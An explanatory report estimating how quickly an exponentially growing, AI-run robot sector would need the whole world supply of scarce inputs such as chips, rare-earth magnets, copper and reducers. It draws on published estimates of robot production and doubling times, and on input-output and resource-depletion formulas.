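# How long an exponentially growing robot sector could expand before it needed the whole world supply of chips, rare earths, copper and precision parts

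## The robot sector and the inputs it buys

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, which then build still more. The idea rests on the claim that the size of the workforce limits physical production, however cheap machines become, because a company that builds a second factory today has to find a second set of workers and cannot manufacture them. If AI systems could run robots well enough to do all the manual work in an economy, factories could build the robots to do that work, and output could keep growing for as long as the factories could get materials and parts.

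*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, describes three stages of industrial growth. First, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. Then robots under AI control replace those workers in fully autonomous factories. Finally, very small machines build things by nanotechnology. The subject here is the second stage.

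Forethought expects robots to be made by an array of machines spread over many plants. Each machine would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole array, not any single robot, could reproduce itself. In this report, "robot sector" means the robots, factories and supporting equipment in that array, which expand by making more of themselves but still buy some inputs from the human-run economy. The sector's doubling time is how long its yearly production of robots takes to double.

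*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sets out the economic case most fully. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining investment replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An economy that could build its own workers would have good reason to invest much more of its output in machinery. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even with no new technology beyond the AI.

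All of this assumes AI that can do anything a human worker can, at a competitive cost. Binder does not claim to know whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

### Why a young robot sector still has to buy things

A mature robot sector might need nothing from outside. Binder argues that it would run its own mines, power stations and assembly lines, and that natural resources alone would not prevent explosive growth, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing overall growth much. If the mines and chip plants double along with the robots, the sector's growth is not limited by a fixed supply of inputs.

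A young sector, by contrast, starts with few robots and relies on existing suppliers. Robots that can assemble other robots are still far from being able to open a copper mine. Binder expects that in the early years investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, machine tools will run short and the prices of physical goods will rise. In his model of the transition, robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. Forethought also expects a period in which people help make the robots and existing factories switch to producing them. This help speeds up the start, because the sector does not have to build everything from scratch, but it also makes the sector depend on industries that grow much more slowly.

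The supply of most robot components would not limit production for a long time. Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, use much the same things as cars: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, compare the world output of each component with the amount that robots need. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for instance, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The researchers reach similar conclusions for bearings, batteries and wiring, at least for a tenfold or hundredfold rise in robot production.

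The inputs that matter are the scarce ones, which the sector must buy and whose world output grows much more slowly than the sector does. This report covers four groups of them, which are precision parts, chips, rare-earth magnets and copper.

Precision parts turn the spin of a motor into the controlled movement of a limb. An electric motor turns fast but with little force. A reducer, a compact gearbox between the motor and the joint, lowers the speed and raises the turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. Where the mechanism needs a straight push, precision screws convert the motor's spin into linear motion. Sensors in the joints measure position and force.

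Chips in a robot process the signals from its cameras and joint sensors and compute what the motors should do next. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), humanoids have the most complex computing of any robots and industrial robots have some of the simplest. The robot sector also needs chips in data centres, where companies train the AI models that control robots and may run some of those models too.

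A robot's motors contain rare-earth magnets, made from neodymium and a few related metals. When current flows through a motor's coils, the coils push against the magnets' field and the motor turns. A stronger magnet lets a smaller, lighter motor produce the same force, which matters a lot in a robot because it has to carry its own motors and battery.

Copper carries electricity through a robot's motor coils and wiring. The sector also needs copper for the factories, transformers and power lines it uses to build and charge its robots.

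The amount of each input a robot needs is uncertain. CSET calls it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their components, partly because the industry has no standard bill of materials, the list of a product's parts and their quantities. For example, two humanoids of the same height can have very different hands.

### When a doubling quantity meets a flat one

The robot sector's demand for an input keeps doubling, while world output of that input barely grows. This report estimates how long it would take for demand to equal output.

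Suppose the world makes 1,000 of some part each year and every robot needs one. Suppose also that the robot sector builds ten robots in its first year and doubles its production every year after that.

| Year | Robots built, and parts needed | Share of the 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 40 | 4% |
| 4 | 80 | 8% |
| 5 | 160 | 16% |
| 6 | 320 | 32% |
| 7 | 640 | 64% |
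| 8 | 1,280 | 128% |

For the first four years, the part's other buyers would hardly notice the robot sector's purchases. In the seventh year the sector takes almost two-thirds of everything the world makes, and in the eighth it needs more than the world makes. Even if the part's makers increase their output by an ordinary 3% each year, they reach only about 1,230 by the eighth year, short of the 1,280 the sector needs.

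The absorption date is the point at which the sector's demand equals the whole of annual world supply, and here it falls between the seventh year and the eighth. Shortages and high prices would come earlier, because carmakers and phone makers use many of the same inputs and would not readily give up their share. But the part's makers would be unlikely to keep their growth at 3% when faced with so much demand, which would push the absorption date back. How far back depends on how quickly they could expand.

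### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

For a starting point, Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each main type the world made in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | electronics and car manufacturing |
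| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | about 16 million | mixed, with a recent surge in military use |

The figure for arms now looks slightly low. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that more than 600,000 industrial robots were installed in 2025, up 11% from 2024. It forecasts 655,000 for 2026.

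Counts of humanoid robots change every quarter and differ between sources. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure as Epoch. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, reports more than 18,000 for the same year. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese production at 12,800, or about 90% of the world total, which implies roughly 14,000 worldwide.

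Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ more for the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives the lowest, about 19,100, from the firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports IDC's total of nearly 25,000, of which a little over 19,000 came from China. But *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may be based on different definitions of "humanoid"; Counterpoint's ranking includes a company that sells a wheeled machine with two arms. If the sector grows exponentially, a twofold difference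 in the starting count changes the time it takes to reach a given size by one doubling time.

More than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint figures that Eastmoney reported on 4 December (*机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). The total since January passed 38,000. For the full year, Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global nearly 60,000. Either forecast would mean that production at least tripled from 2025.

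This growth is fast, but it does not come from the robots' own work. By IDC's count, more than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research found that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026, fewer than 3,000 machines, went to manufacturing, and another 5% went to warehousing and logistics. MERICS reports that the humanoids working in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

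Counterpoint Research mentions aggressive plans at Tesla and the American start-up Figure to use robots on their own production lines. For now, human engineers run the process. *BotQ*, Figure's description of its humanoid factory, describes them dividing assembly into stations, choosing the tools and deciding which steps to automate. Industrial arms have helped to build other robots for years, and the world's factories have 5 million industrial robots. Their number rose by 9% in 2025, according to IFR. That is healthy growth for an ordinary industry, but much slower than the growth of one that uses its output to expand its own production.

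No self-expanding robot sector exists, so the results are given in years after one starts, not as calendar dates. The calculations assume a starting size of 16,000 humanoids, the 2025 figure.

This report counts robots in humanoids partly because Denain and Rivière work out how many humanoids a year the present supply of each component could support, so the count can be compared directly with their figures. Forethought also expects many of the early machines to be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for a human operator. The early period matters here because the sector still depends on outside suppliers then. However, about 35 robot arms are made each year for every humanoid, and Binder pictures the workforce of an automated economy as arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases, with few machines that look like people. Forethought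 agrees about the long run. A sector made up of other machines would use the same motors, gears and chips in different proportions.

The recent growth rate of humanoids is a less reliable guide than their number. Denain and Rivière estimate a doubling time of six months, but they think this trend is probably anomalous because it started from a tiny base and most buyers do not yet need the robots to do useful work.

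## How to calculate the date when demand equals world supply

The date when robot makers' demand for an input equals world supply depends on four quantities: how many robots the sector builds per year at the start, how much of the input each robot needs, how much of it the world produces per year, and how long robot production takes to double. The following example uses an invented metal to show how to combine them.

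| Symbol | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | robots built per year at the start | 16,000 |
| *i* | input intensity, the amount of the input needed for each robot produced | 5 kg |
| *S* | world supply per year | 80,000 tonnes |
| *T* | doubling time of robot production | 1 year |

At the start the sector needs *i* × *P* of the metal each year, which comes to 80 tonnes, or a thousandth of world supply. After *t* years robot production has doubled *t*/*T* times, so yearly demand has grown to *iP* × 2^(*t*/*T*). On the absorption date this equals the supply:

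*iP* × 2^(*t*/*T*) = *S*

Dividing both sides by *iP* leaves the number of times over that demand has to grow:

2^(*t*/*T*) = *S* / *iP*

The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number. Taking it on both sides and multiplying by *T* gives the date:

*t* = *T* × log₂(*S* / *iP*)

In the example, *S*/*iP* is 1,000. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so log₂(1,000) is just under ten. If the robot sector doubles every year, it would need the world's whole output of the metal after about ten years.

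The same result follows from the supply ceiling, which is the number of robots a year that the whole world supply could make. Here the ceiling is *S*/*i*, or 16 million robots a year, and production has to double ten times to reach it from 16,000 a year. Denain and Rivière calculate their ceilings this way, dividing the world output of a component by the number in each robot.

### When supply grows and robots need less

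Neither the supply nor the intensity would stay fixed for ten years. Mining companies would open new mines, and engineers would look for designs that use less of an expensive metal. To include both, it is easier to work with continuous growth rates. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *r* multiplies by e^(*rt*) in *t* years, where e is about 2.718. It doubles when e^(*rT*) equals 2, so

*r* = ln 2 / *T* ≈ 0.693 / *T*

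where ln is the natural logarithm, the power to which e must be raised to give a number. A one-year doubling time therefore corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.693 per year, even though production rises by 100% over the year, because the growth compounds within the year. For small rates the difference hardly matters: 5% continuous growth is 5.1% from one year to the next.

Now let supply grow at a rate *g* and let intensity fall at a rate *k*. After *t* years the sector builds *P*e^(*rt*) robots a year, each robot needs *i*e^(−*kt*) of the metal, and the world produces *S*e^(*gt*). Setting demand equal to supply and moving all the growth to one side gives

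e^((*r* − *g* − *k*)*t*) = *S* / *iP*

and so

*t* = ln(*S* / *iP*) / (*r* − *g* − *k*)

With *g* and *k* at zero, this is the earlier formula in different notation.

Suppose that output of the invented metal grows by 5% a year and that each robot needs 5% less of it every year. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and dividing that by 0.693 − 0.10 gives a wait of 11.6 years. The wait without these improvements was ten years, so they delay the date by less than two years. The same improvements would add much more time if the robot sector grew more slowly. If it doubled only every five years, *r* would be 0.139, and the wait would be 50 years without the improvements and about 180 years with them.

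If *g* + *k* is at least as large as *r*, the date never arrives, because demand grows but its share of world supply stays level or shrinks. Most growing industries stay within their supply this way, but it would be hard for a sector that doubles every year or two. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (Kavlak, McNerney and colleagues, 2015) found that the fastest production growth for any of 32 metals over an 18-year period was 14.7% a year, which doubles output in about five years. Even if supply grew that fast, a sector doubling every two years would have to cut the metal in each robot by around 20% a year to keep its share of supply from rising.

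The formula treats *g* and *k* as constants, but both would change. Supply would probably grow faster as demand rose. Intensity can fall only so far before a motor stops working, unless engineers replace the metal with something else.

### How far an error moves the date

Supply, intensity and starting production are all inside the logarithm, so multiplying any one of them by a given factor moves the date by a fixed number of doubling times, whatever the original date. Halving the intensity or doubling world supply doubles the ceiling, which delays the date by one doubling time. A tenfold error in either moves the date by log₂(10), or about 3.3 doubling times.

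The doubling time sits outside the logarithm and multiplies the whole wait. If production takes twice as long to double, every date is twice as far away. For the invented metal, with supply and intensity constant, the number of years until the absorption date is:

| Intensity | Ceiling, robots per year | Doublings | *T* = 6 months | *T* = 1 year | *T* = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 160 million | 13.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
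| 5 kg | 16 million | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 50 kg | 1.6 million | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

With a one-year doubling time, a hundredfold difference in the amount of material per robot moves the date by less than seven years. At 5 kg per robot, a fourfold difference in doubling time moves it by 15 years. Poor data on robot parts is therefore less of a problem than it first appears. If an estimate of the metal in a humanoid is wrong by a factor of three, the date shifts by only 1.6 doublings, whereas the same error in the doubling time makes the time until that date wrong by a factor of three.

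Growing supply and falling intensity make these shifts somewhat longer. A change by a factor of *f* moves the date by ln *f* / (*r* − *g* − *k*) years. With the 5% rates used above and a one-year doubling time, halving the intensity delays the date by 14 months instead of 12. When *g* + *k* is close to *r*, small errors in any of the rates can move the date by decades, so a single date is of little use.

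### Other buyers

Shortages would start before the robot sector's demand equals world supply, because other industries already buy nearly all of the hypothetical metal in this example. Denain and Rivière treat their ceilings as theoretical maximums for the same reason.

Replacing *S* in the formula with a fraction of *S* gives the date when the robot sector needs that fraction of world supply. Demand reaches 10% of supply 3.3 doublings before it reaches 100%. In the example, it reaches 10% after 6.6 years, when the sector builds 1.6 million robots a year. If other buyers would give up no more than a tenth of the metal at any price the robot makers would pay, supply would start to limit the sector's growth then, more than three years before the absorption date.

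How much they would give up depends on the input, because buyers with a good substitute leave the market when the price rises, while those without one bid against the robot makers. It is therefore more useful to treat scarcity as a period that begins when robot makers need around a tenth of supply and ends on the absorption date. If supply is fixed, this period lasts 3.3 doubling times for every input, however plentiful the input was at the start.

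Kavlak and colleagues studied whether the supply of rare metals such as indium and tellurium could keep up with solar power. For each metal, they added the amount that solar panels would need in 2030 to the amount that other buyers would want by then, assuming that other uses kept growing at their past rate. They then calculated how fast production would have to grow to meet the combined demand, rather than the date when demand would equal supply.

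The same can be done for the invented metal. If other uses grow by 2% a year, then after ten years they take about 97,000 tonnes and robots take 82,000. Production has to rise from 80,000 tonnes to about 179,000, an average of 8.4% a year. However, the required growth is only 2% in the first year, when robots use very little of the metal, and 31% in the tenth. In the fifth or sixth year, a mining company's orders would give it little reason to prepare for that increase.

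### Robots built and robots in use

A supply ceiling limits how many robots the sector can build in a year, but what the sector can do depends more on how many robots are at work. When growth is steady, a simple relation links the two numbers.

Let *N* be the number of robots in use and let *d* be the replacement rate, the fraction of them that wear out each year. The number in use grows by the robots built minus the robots that wear out. In steady exponential growth it also grows at the same rate *r* as production, so *rN* = *P* − *dN*, or

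*P* = (*r* + *d*) × *N*

Suppose a tenth of the robots wear out each year. A sector that doubles every year has *r* + *d* = 0.793, so when its production reaches the ceiling of 16 million robots a year, it has about 20 million in use. A sector that doubles every four years has *r* + *d* = 0.273 and has about 59 million in use when it reaches the same ceiling. The slower sector has more robots because it has been accumulating them for longer. Most of the faster sector's robots are less than a year old.

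A fast-growing sector therefore reaches its supply limits while it still has fairly few robots in use. That number would keep growing afterwards, but no longer exponentially. If production stayed at 16 million a year, the number in use would rise for decades towards 160 million, the level at which as many robots would wear out each year as were built.

### What counts as the metal a robot needs

The 5 kg per robot in the example is the input intensity, the amount of an input that the sector needs for each robot it produces. Intensity and supply have to refer to the same stage of processing. If supply is measured in tonnes of refined metal, intensity has to be measured in refined metal too, not in ore or finished magnets.

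Direct intensity is the amount of metal in the robot itself, which can be measured by taking the robot apart and weighing the metal. Suppose the 5 kg is direct intensity. Total intensity also includes the metal lost in manufacturing and the robot's share of the metal in the factories, power supply and data centres built to make and run it. The absorption date should be calculated from total intensity, because the robot sector has to buy all of this metal. Direct intensity is easier to find, but using it gives a date that is too late.

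#### Manufacturing losses

Kavlak and colleagues give a formula for the metal in solar panels that is a good model for any manufactured product. They measure intensity per unit of generating capacity:

intensity = (thickness × density × metal fraction) / (sunlight × efficiency × utilisation × yield)

The numerator is the mass of metal in each square metre of the panel's light-absorbing layer. Dividing it by sunlight times efficiency, which is the power a square metre produces, gives the metal per watt in a finished panel. The last two terms correct for losses. Utilisation is the fraction of purchased metal that ends up in the layer, and yield is the fraction of production that becomes working panels.

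The paper gives a utilisation of 50% and a yield of 85% for tellurium in the panels of the time. A gigawatt of finished panels contained about 66 tonnes of tellurium, but manufacturers had to buy 156 tonnes to make them. An estimate based only on the tellurium in finished panels would have understated demand by more than half and put the absorption date more than one doubling time too late.

The formula also shows where savings can come from. In the most optimistic case for 2030, tellurium purchases fall from 156 tonnes per gigawatt to 19, which would delay the absorption date by three doubling times. A thinner layer would contribute 1.3 of these, less waste 1.1 and higher efficiency 0.6. Such savings are limited, because a factory that already puts 95% of its tellurium into the panel, as in the optimistic case, has almost nothing left to gain from reducing waste.

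For a robot, the mass of metal in the finished machine replaces the first steps of the formula, and the corrections stay the same. Suppose the hypothetical robot contains 5 kg of the metal. If 70% of the metal its makers buy ends up in parts, and 90% of the parts pass inspection, each robot requires 5 / (0.7 × 0.9), or 7.9 kg. Scrap that the makers melt down and reuse does not count as lost.

The formula for the absorption date depends on the number of robots, not the work they do, so it has no term equivalent to a solar panel's efficiency. A robot that worked twice as fast would need no less metal, although the sector could do the same work with half as many robots.

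#### Indirect use

Suppliers use the input too. In his Nobel lecture, *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), the economist Leontief gives the example of the chemical industry, which uses coal both as a raw material and indirectly, through electricity from coal-fired power stations. Input-output analysis, which Leontief developed, counts both uses. It starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing an industry's purchases of each input by the industry's output gives what he calls its "cooking recipe", the amount of each input needed for one unit of output.

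The recipes depend on one another. Steelmakers need electricity and power stations need steel, so there is no obvious place to stop counting. Suppose that producing 1 kg of the invented metal wears away 0.1 kg of the same metal in electrodes. To deliver 7.9 kg to robot makers, the smelters have to produce another 0.79 kg for their own electrodes, then a further 0.079 kg to produce that, and so on. The amounts shrink quickly, and the total is 7.9 / (1 − 0.1), or about 8.8 kg.

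Leontief's method does this for all industries at once. Let *x* be the list of every industry's total output, *y* the list of goods delivered to final buyers, and *A* the table of recipes. Total output has to cover the goods that industries use up in production, which is *Ax*, as well as the goods delivered:

*x* = *Ax* + *y*

Rearranging gives (*I* − *A*)*x* = *y*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The solution is

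*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *y*

The table (*I* − *A*)⁻¹, which economists call the Leontief inverse, lists how much each industry has to produce, directly and indirectly, for one unit of each final good. The electrode calculation is the single-product case, where the inverse is 1 / (1 − 0.1).

*Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts* (Horowitz and Planting, 2006), a handbook from the American statistics agency that compiles these tables, shows that delivering a $20,000 car took about $53,000 of output across American industry. That included $16,000 from carmakers, $8,700 from parts makers and even $20 from livestock farms. The total exceeds the price of the car because it counts the value of a sheet of steel once when the steelmaker sells it and again as part of the door.

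These tables give values in money, so a last step converts them to tonnes. *Tracing metal footprints via global renewable power value chains* multiplies the Leontief inverse by the amount of metal ore each industry extracts per unit of output. The result is the amount of metal ore mined worldwide to produce a unit of electricity.

The method has weaknesses that matter for robots. It assumes that inputs rise in proportion to demand, so that, as Horowitz and Planting explain, a 50% rise in demand for a product means a 50% rise in all of its inputs. That is reasonable for a 50% rise but doubtful for a thousandfold one. The industries in the tables are also broad. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) had to treat power-grid equipment as part of a general category for electrical machinery, and to use customs codes to separate materials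 that its product groups combined. Humanoid robots are so new that an analyst would have to use the input mix of a similar product, such as cars or industrial machinery.

#### The factories themselves

A more serious problem is that the standard calculation leaves out factories. Statisticians treat a new machine or building as a final purchase, like a car bought by a family, rather than as an input to other goods. So the $53,000 of output needed to make the car includes the steel in the car and the electricity that ran the plant, but not the steel used to build the plant.

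Leaving out capital goods, such as buildings and machines, misses much of the demand for minerals. *The capital load of global material footprints* includes these goods in its calculations for 49 countries and regions from 1995 to 2015. They accounted for about 50–60% of the minerals used to produce what people consumed. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital*, found that making machinery alone used 30% of the world's metal production in 2019. If capital goods also account for half of the robot sector's use of an input, leaving them out makes the calculated date when demand equals world supply one doubling time too late.

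Factories may account for more than half of the metal the sector needs, because a sector that doubles quickly has to build factories quickly. Suppose that the factory equipment needed to build one robot a year contains 10 kg of the invented metal and that 5% of this equipment wears out each year. If production grows at the rate *r*, the sector has to add equipment at that rate and replace what wears out, so it puts 10 × (*r* + 0.05) kg into factories for each robot it builds. With a one-year doubling time that is 7.4 kg, more than the robot itself contains. With a four-year doubling time it is 2.2 kg, because the sector spreads the metal in each factory over many more robots.

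The amount of power supply and data-centre capacity needed depends on the number of robots in use. If this infrastructure takes 4 kg of material per robot and lasts as long as the robot does, each new robot adds 4 kg to demand. Robots that work in the factories don't need a separate entry because *P* already includes them.

| Part of total intensity | With *T* = 1 year | With *T* = 4 years |
|---|---|---|
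| Inside the robot (direct intensity) | 5.0 kg | 5.0 kg |
| Lost in manufacturing | 2.9 kg | 2.9 kg |
| Used up by the smelters | 0.9 kg | 0.9 kg |
| Factories | 7.4 kg | 2.2 kg |
| Power supply and data centres | 4.0 kg | 4.0 kg |
| Total | about 20 kg | about 15 kg |

Total intensity in the fast-growing sector is four times direct intensity, so the ceiling falls from 16 million robots a year to 4 million, and demand equals world supply after eight doublings instead of ten. The sector that doubles every four years needs a quarter less metal per robot, so it reaches its ceiling less than half a doubling later. The supply ceiling therefore depends on how fast the sector grows, but this changes the date much less than the doubling time does directly.

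### Stocks that run out

These calculations use the world's annual metal production. A more familiar question is when the metal in the ground will run out. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Albert Bartlett, 1978) gives a formula for the "exponential expiration time", which is how long a finite stock lasts when consumption grows exponentially.

The difference is that a stock runs out when all the consumption since the start adds up to its size. If yearly demand starts at *iP* and grows at the rate *r*, total consumption after *t* years is the area under the demand curve, (*iP*/*r*) × (e^(*rt*) − 1). Setting this equal to a stock *R* and solving for *t* gives Bartlett's formula:

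*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*rR* / *iP* + 1)

Suppose reserves of the invented metal are 4 million tonnes, enough for 50 years at today's output. The robot sector starts by using 320 tonnes a year, at 20 kg per robot. If the mines could keep up, it would use all the reserves in 13 years, only five years after the absorption date. Counting other buyers' purchases as well, the reserves would run out a few months sooner.

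The two dates are about log₂(*r* × *R*/*S*) doublings apart, where *R*/*S* is the number of years that reserves would last at current output, so the gap does not depend on how much metal a robot needs. With a one-year doubling time, the gap is 5.1 doublings if reserves equal 50 years of output and 8.4 if they equal 500 years. For any metal with more than a year or two of reserves, yearly output is the earlier limit. Reserves become the limit only if mining companies double output several times. Reserve estimates would probably change in the meantime, since higher prices make poorer deposits worth mining. For a similar reason, Kavlak and colleagues warn against treating reserves as a fixed limit.

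Bartlett assumes that consumption grows at a steady rate until the stock is gone and then drops to zero. No real industry would behave like that, but he uses the assumption to show what a policy of unending growth implies. In his best-known illustration, a single bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, the population doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is only 3% full. Bartlett points out that three more empty bottles would quadruple the space but give the bacteria only two more minutes of growth.

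Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same reasoning to energy. They write every waiting time as a constant divided by the growth rate. The constant is the logarithm of the ratio of the resource to demand, so even an enormous resource has a modest constant. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors, holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. That is about 24 doublings, which would take about 110 years at the 15% growth rate that the paper draws from AI data centres.

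For resources that arrive at a fixed rate, such as sunlight, the paper's formula is the same as the one for the absorption date with a constant supply. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. At 15% growth, demand would take 133 years longer to reach the Sun's whole output than to reach the Earth's share, by the paper's rounded figures.

Those years are not a forecast, because the calculation starts from all the energy the world uses today and grows it at the pace of AI's electricity use, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's share alone would make the initial figure more than sixty times smaller but add only at least six doublings, or about 28 years, to each date, which illustrates the rule. The supply of sunlight is fixed, but mining companies can open more mines, so for metals and machine parts the growth of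 supply may matter as much as its present size.

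## How fast the robot sector could double, and from what starting size

How soon the robot sector would need the whole world supply of any input depends on how long robot production takes to double. No self-expanding robot sector exists yet, so nobody can measure its doubling time. Researchers have estimated it from current robot production, from industries that expanded quickly in wartime, and from the rate at which factories could reproduce their own equipment. Most of their estimates fall between six months and two years.

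### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière measured how quickly production of each type of robot grew from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 10 months |
| Drones | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 98 months |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped figure more than the humanoid one. Quadruped production grew from a few thousand a year to about 81,000, mostly because companies wanted them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers now sell basic models for about $1,600. Robot arms are the oldest type and grow slowest, but China's manufacturing expansion set off a new wave of growth in the 2010s after a long plateau.

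Humanoid production has kept up its pace of growth in 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC's count for the first half of the year was 432% higher than a year earlier, a doubling time of five months. According to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Counterpoint Research found a rise of close to 300%, a doubling time of about six months. If the trend continued until 2031, the world would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière consider this much more speculative than the same extrapolation for other robots.

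### What happens when demand jumps

If robots became able to do most manual jobs, orders would rise far above the current trend. To estimate how factories might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at past demand shocks, sudden and large rises in demand that make producers expand much faster. They compared how much yearly production multiplied before and after each shock. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

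| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times | 5 months |
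| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière find most comparable to robots, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Rubber and drones fall outside this range.

Quadruped production doubles every 10 months, so it multiplies by about 2.3 each year. Under the same range, a shock of the same size would raise that multiple to between 3.2 and 5.1. Denain and Rivière put the resulting doubling time at 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature types such as arms and drones.

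These cases may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Wartime governments could order car companies to build tanks, a power that robot makers lack. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would have more reason to pay for fast expansion.

New factories would also take time to open. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, so it would be faster to convert an existing car plant, which takes six to ten months.

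Companies can build many factories at once, so a long construction time does not rule out fast growth. But the longer construction takes, the more capacity they have to commit to in advance. If factories take nine months to build and production doubles every year, the factories under construction at any moment must have 68% as much capacity as those already running. If they take two years, they must have 300% as much. With two-year construction and a six-month doubling time, this rises to 1,500%, and few investors would pay for that much capacity without being very sure of future demand.

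Denain and Rivière apply these considerations to a scenario where the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year and growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. The historical cases alone would suggest production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for construction delays and parts shortages, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The lower range implies that production doubles every 9 to 12 months on average over the three years, and the higher range implies every 6 to 8 months, even though companies would spend much of the first year building factories.

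### How fast machines could reproduce themselves

In that scenario, people build the robots. A self-expanding sector's growth would instead depend on how quickly its equipment could produce an equal amount of new equipment.

Forethought estimates this in two ways. The first compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion, so they would need about two years to produce as much as their own capital is worth. (Forethought's note misprints both figures as billions and gives the formula upside down. The value of the capital should be divided by the yearly output.)

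The doubling time would be somewhat shorter than two years, because new factories would start producing before then. If manufacturers reinvested everything and new equipment started producing immediately, their capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and would double in 1.4 years. Wear and construction time would make the doubling time longer again.

The calculation leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but Forethought expects automated factories to make up for this by running day and night. It also thinks that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate of the doubling time is a year or less. The effect of AI management is the least certain part of this estimate, because no factory has yet been managed this way.

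The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid would take to earn back its construction cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much work, because it would work three times as many hours and, directed by AI, would work as well as the best workers. It would then earn $240,000 a year and, at a cost of about $100,000, pay for itself in five months.

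However, the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of use. A sector that doubles every year has to build a second set of factories within the year, which makes this part of the cost about ten times higher. Building them quickly also adds to the cost. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

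Forethought gives this second method less weight, with good reason. Wages measure how much people will pay for labour while it is scarce, so they are a poor guide to how much steel, machinery and robot time it takes to make another robot. By the end of its appendix, Forethought describes the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years", longer than either calculation suggests.

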